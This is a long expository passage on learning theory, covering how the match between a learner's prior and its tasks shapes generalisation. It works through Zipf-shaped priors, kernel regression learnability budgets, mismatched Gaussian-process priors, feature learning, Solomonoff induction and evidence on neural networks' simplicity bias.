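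The steep prior in the rough model above approximately follows Zipf's law, because a function of complexity $K$ has a rank of about $2^K$ and a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$. The shallow prior gives the function of rank $r$ a weight proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 2/3$.

Mingard claims that a Zipf-shaped prior is necessary for efficient learning. His main theorem states that if $\alpha$ is below 1, the error on unseen inputs stays above some positive number however many inputs there are, when the learner trains on a fixed fraction $q$ of them. The argument ranks functions by their similarity to the target, which he treats as the best case. The target comes first, then the functions that differ from it on one input, then those that differ on two, and so on. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior concentrates on those whose error rate $\epsilon$ on unseen inputs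 maximises

$$(1-q)\,H(\epsilon) - \alpha\,H\bigl((1-q)\epsilon\bigr),$$

where $H(\epsilon)$ = −$\epsilon$ ln $\epsilon$ − (1 − $\epsilon$) ln(1 − $\epsilon$). The first term counts the functions with that error rate, and the second gives their prior weight. For $\alpha$ = 1 the maximum is at zero error. If the learner trains on half the inputs, it is at 0.002 for $\alpha$ = 0.9, 0.05 for 0.8, 0.17 for 2/3 and 0.29 for 1/2.

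However, this ranking isn't the best case. With 128 inputs, 64 training labels and $\alpha$ = 2/3, the functions that are wrong on exactly one unseen input have nearly six times the target's weight in total under Mingard's ranking, and they all fit the training data. If the target stays first but all the other functions are in random order, very few of the highly ranked ones fit the training data. All the other functions that fit then have only about a millionth of the target's weight in total, so the learner finds the target almost every time, although its prior is flatter than Zipf's law. The same holds for larger problems, as long as the learner trains on more than a fraction 1 − $\alpha$ of the inputs.

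So the theorem needs an extra assumption, for instance that functions similar to the target have similar prior weights. This is plausible for neural networks, since changing one label in a simple function usually makes it only slightly more complex. But whether it holds depends on the prior, so necessity doesn't follow from the shape alone. The chapter draws on a manuscript that was unpublished when Mingard submitted the thesis in October 2025.

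The thesis also notes that a learner can do without Zipf's law if it excludes most functions altogether, as the capped learner in the seven-bit study did, but then it can't fit the targets it excludes. Mingard's results show that if a learner's prior is steeper than Zipf's law and it allows for some noise in the labels, it may treat true labels as noise and fail to fit many of the possible targets. He found no network with such a steep prior at initialisation, although high learning rates could make training behave as if the prior were steeper.

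His evidence from trained networks is suggestive. As he raised $\sigma_w$ in a ten-layer network on MNIST, $\alpha$ fell below 1 and the test error rose. The errors lay between his lower bound and a PAC-Bayes upper bound. But to calculate the upper bound he had to assume it was exact at $\sigma_w = 1$, so the comparison is only a partial test.

Zipf's law also does not restrict which functions are most probable. Mingard gives the example of a prior that treats every pair of inputs as equally similar, which can follow Zipf's law closely but contains no information about how the inputs are related. He found that different architectures rank functions differently even though their priors have the same overall shape, and he attributes the architectures' differences in performance to these rankings.

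## Kernel regression, where the match can be calculated

A very wide neural network has a kind of prior called a *Gaussian process*. For such a prior, a short formula gives the learner's expected error on any target, and so shows which targets the prior suits and how badly the learner does on the others.

### Gaussian-process priors and wide networks

A Gaussian process is a prior over real-valued functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the means are zero, as people usually assume, the prior depends only on its *kernel* $K(x,x')$, the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* describes two common kernels. Functions drawn with $K = e^{-|x-x'|/l}$ are too jagged to have a slope anywhere, while those drawn with $K = e^{-|x-x'|^2/2l^2}$ are perfectly smooth. In both,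 $l$ sets the distance over which the function changes noticeably.

After $n$ examples the posterior is Gaussian too, and its mean at a new input is

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \delta\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the training labels, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values between training inputs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\delta$ is the noise variance that the learner assumes. The same formula defines *kernel ridge regression*, which many people use without thinking of it as Bayesian, and they call $\delta$ the ridge. Suppose $\delta$ = 0 and the only training example has label 1, at an input where the prior variance is 1. The learner's prediction at any other input then equals the kernel value between that input and the example, which might be 0.8 for a nearby input and 0.1 for a distant one. Setting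 $\delta$ = 1 would halve both predictions.

Wide networks have such priors because of the central limit theorem. A network with one hidden layer outputs a sum of contributions from its hidden units. At random initialisation these contributions are independent, so with enough units the sum is nearly Gaussian. According to *Neural Tangents* (2019), Radford Neal established this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived the kernel for deep networks and used it to make exact Bayesian predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

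Gradient descent on a very wide network also amounts to kernel regression, because each weight moves so little that the output is practically a linear function of the weights. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) sets out two cases. If only the last layer is trained, the kernel is that of the network's implicit prior. If every layer is trained, it is the *neural tangent kernel*, which is large when adjusting the weights to change the output at $x$ also changes the output at $x'$. Averaged over initialisations, a fully trained wide network therefore predicts as a Bayesian learner would, but one whose prior is not quite the network's own.

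### Patterns ranked by the prior

Every kernel has *eigenfunctions* $\phi_i$ and *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$, which satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\bigr] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

The eigenfunctions are patterns from which the prior builds its functions. Each has an average square of 1 over the inputs, and the average product of two different ones is 0. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, write a random draw from the prior as

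$$f(x) = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\xi_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. So $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the coefficient on pattern $i$, or how much of that pattern the learner expects. (These eigenvalues have nothing to do with the learning coefficient λ of singular learning theory.) If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on distance, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, and slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues.

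A target $f = \sum_i v_i\phi_i$ has its own coefficients $v_i$, and its *power* in pattern $i$ is $v_i^2$. From here on, error means average squared error, so a learner that always predicts zero has an error equal to the target's total power.

### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the *learnability* of a pattern as follows. Use the pattern as the target, train on $n$ examples, and take the average product of target and prediction. The result is 0 if the learner has picked up nothing and 1 if it has recovered the whole pattern. They find that

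$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \; n = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is a threshold that falls as data accumulate. The learner has mostly learned patterns with eigenvalues far above it and has hardly begun on those far below. For labels with noise variance $\epsilon^2$, the expected error is

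$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \mathcal{E}_0\Bigl(\sum_i(1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\Bigr), \qquad \mathcal{E}_0 = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i^2}.$$

The factor $\mathcal{E}_0$ is always above 1 and measures overfitting.

Suppose a kernel has eleven patterns, one with eigenvalue 1 and ten with eigenvalue 0.1, and the learner sees two noise-free examples. Without a ridge, $\kappa$ must satisfy 1/(1 + κ) + 10 × 0.1/(0.1 + κ) = 2, which gives κ = 0.62. The favoured pattern has learnability 1/1.62 = 0.62, and each of the others has 0.1/0.72 = 0.14. The overfitting factor is 1.40. If the target is the favoured pattern, the error is 1.40 × 0.38² = 0.21. If it is one of the others, the error is 1.40 × 0.86² = 1.04, which is worse than always answering zero.

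The learner does worse than always predicting zero because it mistakes one pattern for another. When the target is one of the ten, the learner recovers 14% of it on average, which alone would bring the error down to 0.74. But its prediction also varies with which two inputs it saw, and this variation adds 0.30 to the error. Two-thirds of that addition comes from the favoured pattern, which isn't in the target but typically gets a coefficient of about 0.44, positive or negative. The error falls slowly with more data, from 1.09 after one example to 1.04 after two and 0.93 after three.

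The table compares this kernel with two others that have the same eleven patterns, again with two examples.

| Eigenvalues | Learnability, favoured | Learnability, each other | Error, favoured | Error, each other | Average error over the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 and ten of 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 10 and ten of 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

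In every row, the eleven learnabilities add up to 2, the number of examples. Simon and colleagues prove that this always happens when there is no ridge. The reason is simple. The prediction then passes through every training label, so it has the form $\hat f(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)f(x_j)$, where $a_j$ equals 1 at example $j$ and 0 at the other examples. Write $\langle g,h\rangle$ for the average product of two functions, and let $\hat f_i$ be the prediction when the target is $\phi_i$. Then

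$$\sum_i\langle\phi_i,\hat f_i\rangle = \sum_j\sum_i\langle\phi_i,a_j\rangle\,\phi_i(x_j) = \sum_j a_j(x_j) = n.$$

The inner sum is the expansion of $a_j$ in its patterns, evaluated at $x_j$, so it equals $a_j(x_j) = 1$. With a ridge, the prediction no longer passes through the labels, so $a_j(x_j)$ is below 1 and the total is less than $n$.

This result is a quantitative no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert's version averages over every possible function, whereas this one needs only as many functions as there are patterns. Changing the kernel can only move learnability from some patterns to others. When the top eigenvalue in the example rises from 1 to 10, the favoured pattern gains 0.31 in learnability and each of the other ten loses 0.03.

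The errors, unlike the learnabilities, don't have a fixed sum. Equal eigenvalues give the lowest average error over the eleven patterns, which follows from the optimality theorem when every pattern is equally common. With eleven equally likely inputs, the kernel with equal eigenvalues treats each input as unrelated to the others. The learner then memorises the two labels it has seen and answers zero for the other nine inputs, so its error is 9/11, or 0.82. The kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 has a lower error than this only on targets with more than about 27% of their power in the favoured pattern.

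Simon and colleagues also use the budget to show that a target can be easy to describe but very hard to learn. The parity function on $d$ binary inputs gives +1 or −1 according to whether the number of ones is even or odd. For a fully connected network, the kernel's patterns on such inputs are the parities of subsets of the inputs. When $d$ is odd, the parity of all $d$ inputs has the lowest eigenvalue among the $2^{d-1}$ parities of odd-sized subsets. Their learnabilities sum to at most $n$, so the lowest, that of the full parity, is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. With 21 inputs, the learner needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, to bring the error below 1/4.

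The fixed sum is an exact theorem, but the formulas for $\kappa$ and the error are not rigorous, because they treat the values of the patterns at a random input as if they were independent Gaussian numbers. Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found good agreement for kernel regression and for trained networks with 500 units per layer. When they varied the width in one experiment, the agreement held even at 20 units.

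### Task-model alignment

Canatar and colleagues derived an equivalent error formula with methods from statistical physics, and used it to measure how well a kernel suits a task. With the patterns in order of decreasing eigenvalue, the *cumulative power*

$$C(\rho) = \frac{\sum_{i\le\rho}v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

is the fraction of the target's power in the top $\rho$ patterns. They call this *task-model alignment*. From their formula they prove that if one target has higher cumulative power than another at every $\rho$, the learner's error, relative to the target's total power, is lower at every sample size. The result holds for a given kernel and input distribution and noise-free labels.

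One experiment used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same on both sets of images, but the cumulative power rose much faster for 0s and 1s, and the learner needed fewer examples to separate them. The calculated error curves matched the measured ones closely for both tasks. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues were again similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the difference in cumulative power accounted for the difference in difficulty. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to these comparisons, because the two tasks in each involve different images. Canatar and colleagues offer the alignment curves as a heuristic explanation.

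Cumulative power isn't enough to determine which of two kernels is better for a given task. The two uneven kernels in the table rank the patterns identically, so every target has the same cumulative power under both. If a target has 90% of its power in the favoured pattern, the errors are 0.29 for the kernel with top eigenvalue 1 and 0.16 for the one with 10. If it has half its power there, the errors are 0.62 and 0.78, so the second kernel is worse. The eigenvalues matter as well as the ranking because they determine how strongly the learner favours that pattern over the others.

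### When tasks come from a different prior

Sollich studied a learner with the wrong prior. Its tasks are drawn from one Gaussian process, the *teacher*, but its prior is another. His basic calculation assumes that the teacher and learner have kernels with the same patterns and differ only in their eigenvalues and noise levels.

For inputs on a line, the patterns are waves, and the eigenvalue of the $q$th wave typically falls as $q^{-r}$. A larger $r$ means smoother functions. The jagged kernel above has $r = 2$, and the perfectly smooth one behaves as if $r$ were infinite. Suppose the teacher has $r_* = 4$, which gives functions with a slope everywhere but no second derivative. With noisy labels and plenty of data, Sollich's formulas imply the following rates.

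| Learner's $r$ | Error falls as | Extra data for a tenfold lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (too rough) | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| 4 (matched) | $n^{-3/4}$ | 22 times |
| 8 (too smooth) | $n^{-3/8}$ | 460 times |
| infinite | a power of ln $n$ | no fixed factor is enough |

Assuming too much smoothness is worse than assuming too little. The rough learner needs more data than necessary because it fits some of the noise with fast waves. The smooth learner gives fast waves almost no prior variance, so when the target contains them, it treats them as noise until the evidence for them is overwhelming.

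In the section on simple learners, a wrong prior added only a fixed total loss, which the data eventually outweighed. That result holds only if the divergence between the learner's prior and the task distribution is finite. With infinitely many patterns, the divergence between two Gaussian processes with different values of $r$ is infinite, so a mismatch can slow learning permanently. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) gives another example with six-dimensional inputs and no label noise. A learner with the smooth kernel reduces its error faster than any power of $n$ when the teacher has the same kernel, but only as $n^{-1/6}$ when the teacher is jagged. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in error takes a million times as much data.

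If a learner assumes too little noise, its error can stop falling for long stretches, and can even rise, as it gets more data. In one of Sollich's examples, the inputs were strings of ten binary digits and the true noise variance was 1. When the learner assumed a much smaller variance, its error had up to three peaks as the data increased.

Something similar happens when the target contains a pattern with eigenvalue zero, which makes the model wrong as well as the prior. The learner cannot learn this pattern, and its power has the same effect in the error formula as label noise. If 10% of the target's power lies in a twelfth pattern, the kernel with eleven equal eigenvalues has an error of 0.86 after two examples but 1.18 after ten. To fit all ten labels exactly, the learner has to use its eleven patterns to make up for the missing one, which distorts its predictions on other inputs. A ridge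 would reduce this distortion.

The learner's error bars don't reveal the mismatch, because the posterior variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on their labels. A learner with a fixed kernel therefore reports the same confidence whether its predictions are good or terrible. To detect the mismatch, it has to use the labels, for instance by choosing the kernel's length scale and noise level to maximise the marginal likelihood. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a follow-up in which Sollich did this. For binary inputs, the peaks disappeared and the error fell steadily. Such tuning can only choose from the family of kernels supplied.

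*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) drops the assumption that teacher and learner share the same patterns. Its formulas cover many realistic cases, but the paper gives examples where they fail.

### What the calculation needs to know

All these formulas require the target's coefficients $v_i$, which a learner does not know at the start. To get them for real images, Canatar and colleagues decomposed the labels of the whole data set, including the test images. Their curves, like the marginal-likelihood bound in the previous section, can therefore show a match only once the labels are known.

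The kernel's preferences are easier to find out in advance. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for them that requires only the covariance of the inputs. It covers kernels that are unaffected by rotating the inputs, such as those of fully connected networks. The patterns are products of polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data, and the eigenvalue is

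$$\lambda_{\alpha} \approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the data along direction $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the degree of the polynomial in that direction, and $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends on the kernel and the total degree. For the kernel $e^{x\cdot x'}$, every $c$ is 1. If the data have variance 0.3 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a quadratic pattern in the first direction has eigenvalue 0.09, and a linear pattern in the second has only 0.01. The learner is therefore quicker to find a curved dependence on a direction in which images vary a lot than a straight-line dependence on one in which they vary little.

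Karkada and colleagues proved versions of this for Gaussian data and found that it also works well on real images from CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They could then predict the error curves without computing the kernel's patterns numerically. But for real tasks they still had to estimate the target's coefficients from labels, because the covariance of a set of photographs doesn't determine whether the labels people care about depend on the high-variance directions.

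An engineer who knows which functions to expect can build that knowledge into a network. Alberts and Bilionis first choose a kernel, then construct a distribution over the network's weights so that the resulting random functions resemble draws from the corresponding Gaussian process. This makes the prior deliberate rather than accidental, but choosing the kernel still requires knowledge of the problem.

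### Networks that change their kernel

The limit of $n$ on total learnability applies only to learners whose predictions are linear in the labels, as they are with a fixed kernel. Other Bayesian learners can exceed it. Suppose a learner's prior gives each of the eleven patterns in the example a weight of 1/11. If the target is one of these patterns, two noise-free examples will identify it, provided that no two patterns have the same values at both inputs. All eleven patterns then have learnability 1, for a total of 11 instead of 2. The learner does worse on other targets. For example, its prior gives no weight to an even blend of two patterns, which the kernel learner could approximate.

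Networks of ordinary width aren't linear in the labels either, because their features adapt to the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts a *lazy* regime, in which the kernel stays fixed and generalisation depends on its alignment with the target, with a *rich* regime, in which the kernel moves towards the target during training. Networks in the rich regime can need much less data when the initial kernel fits the task badly. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) proves a version of this, in which updating the features produces a new kernel that depends on the target and is better aligned with it.

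Measurements show the same movement. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews work on *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. In one study, the kernel's leading patterns were useless for prediction at first and became predictive as the network began to generalise. A calculation based on the initial kernel would miss this improvement.

How much it would miss depends on the network and the task. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), theories that only rescale the initial kernel account for the error of fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where such networks probably don't learn many features. Convolutional networks can also learn which parts of an image to compare, and can do better than their infinite-width kernels. Even when the kernel changes, the fixed-kernel formula may still predict the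 order in which a network learns. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning networks on polynomials of CIFAR-5m images and found that the networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) argue that kernel approximations are too limited to explain why language and modern vision models succeed. They study artificial data in which a label expands into symbols, each symbol into further symbols, and so on through $L$ levels. If each level has $v$ possible symbols and each symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, a deep network needs about $vm^L$ examples. With $v = m = 10$, three levels, and each symbol expanding into two, it needs about 10,000 examples out of 100 million possible inputs. The network can learn from so few because it treats groups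 of symbols as equivalent when they have the same correlation with the label, which simplifies the problem at the next level up. A fixed kernel can't do this because its patterns don't change in response to the labels.

Feature learning is compatible with Bayesian learning, however. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analyse the best possible learner when the target is itself a network with one hidden layer, about as wide as the number of input dimensions $d$. Each hidden unit responds to one direction in the input, its feature, and contributes to the output with weight $v_i$. The learner can recover feature $i$ only when

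$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends on the type of unit, where $\Delta$ is the noise variance and $\varepsilon$ the learner's current error. Below the threshold it learns essentially nothing about the feature, and at the threshold its knowledge jumps. With a fixed kernel, by contrast, the learnability of every pattern rises smoothly from the first example.

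The derivation isn't rigorous. Simulations of the posterior agreed with it, but they started with the learnable features at their true values, so they don't show that a learner could find those features unaided. Networks trained with a standard optimiser came close to the optimal error rates when their width was near the number of learnable features, while wider ones overfitted. The Bayesian learner in this analysis is also given the correct type of unit, noise level, output weights and distribution of the target's features. Its prior therefore matches the distribution of targets exactly, and its error is an average over that prior. The analysis doesn't cover a learner that has any of these wrong.

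## Universal induction and the claim that real tasks are simple

A kernel learner does well only if its fixed patterns suit the target. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include every pattern that a computer program can generate. This approach, called *universal induction* or Solomonoff induction, still needs a prior over the programs, and Solomonoff gave shorter programs more weight.

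### The prior and its bound

The learner reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each next symbol. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that does the same. Its Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and its prior weight is about

$$w_h = 2^{-K(h)}.$$

Choosing each bit of a program by coin toss would produce such weights, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular 10-bit program then has probability 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

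The ln(1/$w$) bound from the section on simple learners applies directly. If the truth $\mu$ is computable, then

$$\text{total excess log loss} \;\le\; K(\mu)\,\ln 2.$$

If the true distribution has a 200-bit program, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most 139 nats, however many predictions it makes. If the truth is a fixed sequence, each wrong guess adds at least ln 2 nats to this loss, so the learner guesses wrong at most 200 times.

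The prior gives every computable truth positive weight, so the learner has a wrong model only if no computer could simulate the source of the data. The bound also holds for each truth separately, so it doesn't require the assumption that the truth was chosen at random.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that computability is still an assumption about the world. We can avoid this assumption by reading the hypotheses in the bound as competing forecasting methods instead of possible truths. On any sequence, computable or not, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of a method with a $K$-bit program by at most $K$ ln 2 nats. This comparison covers anyone who forecasts by following an algorithm.

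However, Solomonoff's learner isn't an algorithm, and a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows that no algorithm could replace it. For any computable forecaster, we can build a sequence whose next symbol is always one to which the forecaster gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The forecaster then loses at least 0.69 nats on every symbol. Yet a program only slightly longer than the forecaster's own can generate the sequence by running the forecaster and outputting the less probable symbol. Every computable learner, including every neural network, therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as the learner itself.

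Leonid Levin's version of the theory, from around 1970, also includes programs that may stop producing output. A computer can then approximate the learner's mixture but still can't compute it. Sterkenburg argues that a generalised form of Putnam's argument defeats this fix too.

### A language that costs 1,000 bits

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If language B can run an interpreter for language A, any program in A also works in B with the interpreter added at the front. Complexities in B therefore exceed those in A by at most the length of the interpreter. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes this constant as reasonable for reasonable languages, but the theorem also covers languages for which the constant is very large.

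Let A be an ordinary programming language and B a second one. A program in B usually consists of some zeros followed by a single 1, and it outputs that many zeros and then ones forever, so 0001 outputs three zeros and then only ones. But if a program starts with 1,000 zeros, B runs the rest of it as a program in A. B can therefore compute everything that A can by adding 1,000 bits to the program, which raises the permitted loss by 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 nats.

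Suppose that the true sequence is all zeros and that the shortest program for it in A has 20 bits. A learner that uses A loses at most 14 nats. A learner that uses B starts with weight 1/2 on "ones from the start", 1/4 on "one zero, then ones", 1/8 on "two zeros, then ones", and so on. Each new zero rules out one of these programs, but slightly more than half of the remaining weight is always on the program that switches to ones at the next step. The learner therefore predicts a one and is wrong 1,000 times in a row. It loses 693 nats more than the first learner, which is the whole of the extra allowance. After that, the two learners make identical predictions.

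Spread over a million symbols, 693 nats is a negligible 0.0007 nats per symbol, but over the first 1,000 symbols the learner does no better than random guessing. The interpreter could just as easily need a billion bits, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the error bounds as finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

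A learner that only predicts eventually recovers from a bad choice of language, but a learner that acts may not. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that some choices of language make it misbehave drastically. For example, a prior could put most of its weight on worlds where any departure from a certain routine ends all future reward. The agent would then stick to the routine and never collect the evidence that the prior is wrong.

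Several people have looked for a language natural enough to settle the matter. One could accept only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this merely moves the choice to the reference language. Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which depends on all the information the learner already has. A computer with an internet connection can retrieve the text of *Hamlet* with one short command, while specifying it to an isolated computer may require writing out the whole play. They prove that if programs can use all this information, a rival can outpredict the learner only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data.

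This is a sensible way to choose a language, because it doesn't penalise a hypothesis for using facts the learner already has. But the theorem only compares the learner with its rivals. If nothing the learner has is informative about the next task, it will do badly, and so will any other learner in its position.

### Evidence that real data are compressible

Universal induction works well on tasks with short programs. Whether the tasks people care about have short programs is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, and that neural networks share universal induction's preference for short programs.

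They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Anyone with a classifier that gives probabilities can use it to compress a list of labels. A label to which the classifier gives probability $p$ takes about −log₂ $p$ bits, so a good classifier makes the list short. The full description consists of the classifier and the compressed list. But nearly all random lists have no short description, so no short classifier can fit them well. For $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has an average log loss on those data of at least

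$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Bigl(K + 2\log_2 K + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + c\Bigr),$$

where $K$ is the classifier's complexity and $c$ depends on the language. With 10,000 random binary labels, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe loses at least 0.62 nats per label (ignoring $c$), compared with 0.69 for guessing.

So incompressible labels are unlearnable, but compressible labels are not always learnable, because they also have to be simple in a way that suits the learner. Putnam's sequences have short programs, yet the forecaster they were built against never learns them. Parity also has a very short program, but a fully connected network with a fixed kernel needs an enormous number of examples to learn it, as the previous section showed.

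To show that real data are compressible, Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, it compressed to only 837 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, or 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. The probability that uniformly random text would compress as well as the reviews is below 10 to the power of −1.29 billion. This refutes the claim that the data are uniformly random, a hypothesis that few people held. The tests also concern the inputs, whereas a classifier has to learn the labels.

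Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of tabular datasets from many fields and of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases the compressed labels, together with the network and the decompression code, took up much less space than the uncompressed labels. The code was about 2.5 kilobytes of Python, while the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 21 kilobytes uncompressed, so the choice of language isn't negligible even here. They also mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits into 280 characters of code, but only in PyTorch, a library designed for building neural networks.

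### Image networks on tables

In one experiment, they applied convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to tables of data from problems such as predicting airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column became one pixel of a small picture. Convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated. The networks still performed well.

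Goldblum and colleagues then calculated a guarantee from the network's compressed size. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has an error guarantee about 19 percentage points above its training error when trained on 100,000 examples, and about 6 points above when trained on a million. On their tables, the guarantee came close to the measured test error, and they conclude that a preference for simple functions explains almost all of the network's success there.

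The experiment shows that these tables have compressible solutions and that a network designed for another purpose can find them. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training tends to find such solutions, because the experimenters partly imposed the compressibility by letting the weights vary in only 250 to 2,000 random directions and then rounding the results. A guarantee close to the test error also does not show that a preference for simplicity is the best one for tables.

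### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, on number sequences generated by small formulas. The formulas were made of addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$. For example, (2 + $i$) × $i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the small versions did.

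GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of text, so this result is little evidence about its prior before training. To examine that, the paper tests GPT-2, an older model, both with random weights and after training, by having it generate sequences of 100 zeros and ones. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2. Sequences of fair coin tosses have an average complexity of 98.36.

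| GPT-2 version | Average complexity, random weights | Average complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Each average comes from 100,000 samples, so the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is not due to chance. But it is tiny compared with the effect of training, which lowers the average by another 37 to 52.

A small shift in average complexity can hide a very strong preference for the simplest sequences. If constant sequences accounted for the whole shift, they would make up about 0.4% of the untrained model's output, whereas coin tosses would almost never produce one. The other 99.6% would still be as complex as coin tosses. The worse of the two priors in the seven-bit experiment showed the same pattern.

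GPT-2's bias toward simple sequences therefore comes almost entirely from training on text. This supports the claim that text has simple structure, but undermines the idea that an untrained network's bias already matches the structure of the world.

### Small weights and short programs

The training method could add a preference for simplicity that the initial weights lack. Engineers commonly use *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between small weights and short programs for looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and can therefore run any program. The weights have fixed precision, so every non-zero weight has at least some minimum size δ. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$,

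$$\min \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K}{\log_2 K}.$$

The left side is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power $p$ of at least 1, in whichever network computes the function with the smallest such sum. If every non-zero weight has the minimum size, this sum is the number of non-zero weights. The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K$ grows. The logarithm appears because a weight stores information mainly through its position in a large table of mostly zero weights, and specifying a position takes about log₂ $K$ bits.

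For a function of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights. But convergence is slow, and at this size the construction in Musat's proof uses about 375,000 non-zero weights, 7.5 times as many.

Changing the programming language adds a constant to $K$, which makes no difference to the ratio when $K$ is large, so the theorem holds in every language. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to determine which of two particular functions a network will treat as simpler.

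The theorem also concerns the best possible solution under weight decay, not the solution that training finds, and it doesn't carry over to priors. As Musat's networks with independent random weights grow, either the chance of getting one with small total weight goes to zero, or almost every network never produces output. So the implicit prior of these networks doesn't obviously resemble Solomonoff's, and Musat leaves open whether some other distribution of weights would do better.

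### What a guarantee can justify

Suppose that neural networks do prefer simple functions, for whatever reason. Is there an argument that this preference is a good one?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two kinds of learning method. A data-only method takes data and returns a prediction rule, so any preference among rules is implicit in the method. A model-dependent method also takes a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no data-only method performs well on every task, but they don't imply that all model-dependent methods are equally justified.

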